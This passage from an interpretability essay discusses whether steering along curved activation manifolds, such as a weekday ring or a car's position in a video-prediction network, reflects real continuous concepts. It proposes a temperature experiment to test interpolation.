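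The best defence is that weekdays are an unfavourable example, because there are only seven of them and writers rarely need to refer to anything in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car on a hill, where the car can be at any position. They fitted the curve through averages for up to 100 narrow ranges of position, so they had to interpolate much less. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous images. The intermediate points have a clear meaning here because the training frames showed the car at those positions.

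That network isn't a language model, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Temperature would be another good choice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives it as an example of a smoothly varying concept. One could fit a curve through the averages for 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, steer along it at layer 2, and check whether the model treats the point halfway between 10 and 20 as 15. If sensitivity were low only at the four temperatures used for the fit, the seven minima on the weekday ring might also come from how the curve is fitted. If sensitivity were equally low at 15 degrees, the weekday minima would be much better evidence that the weekdays are separate states.
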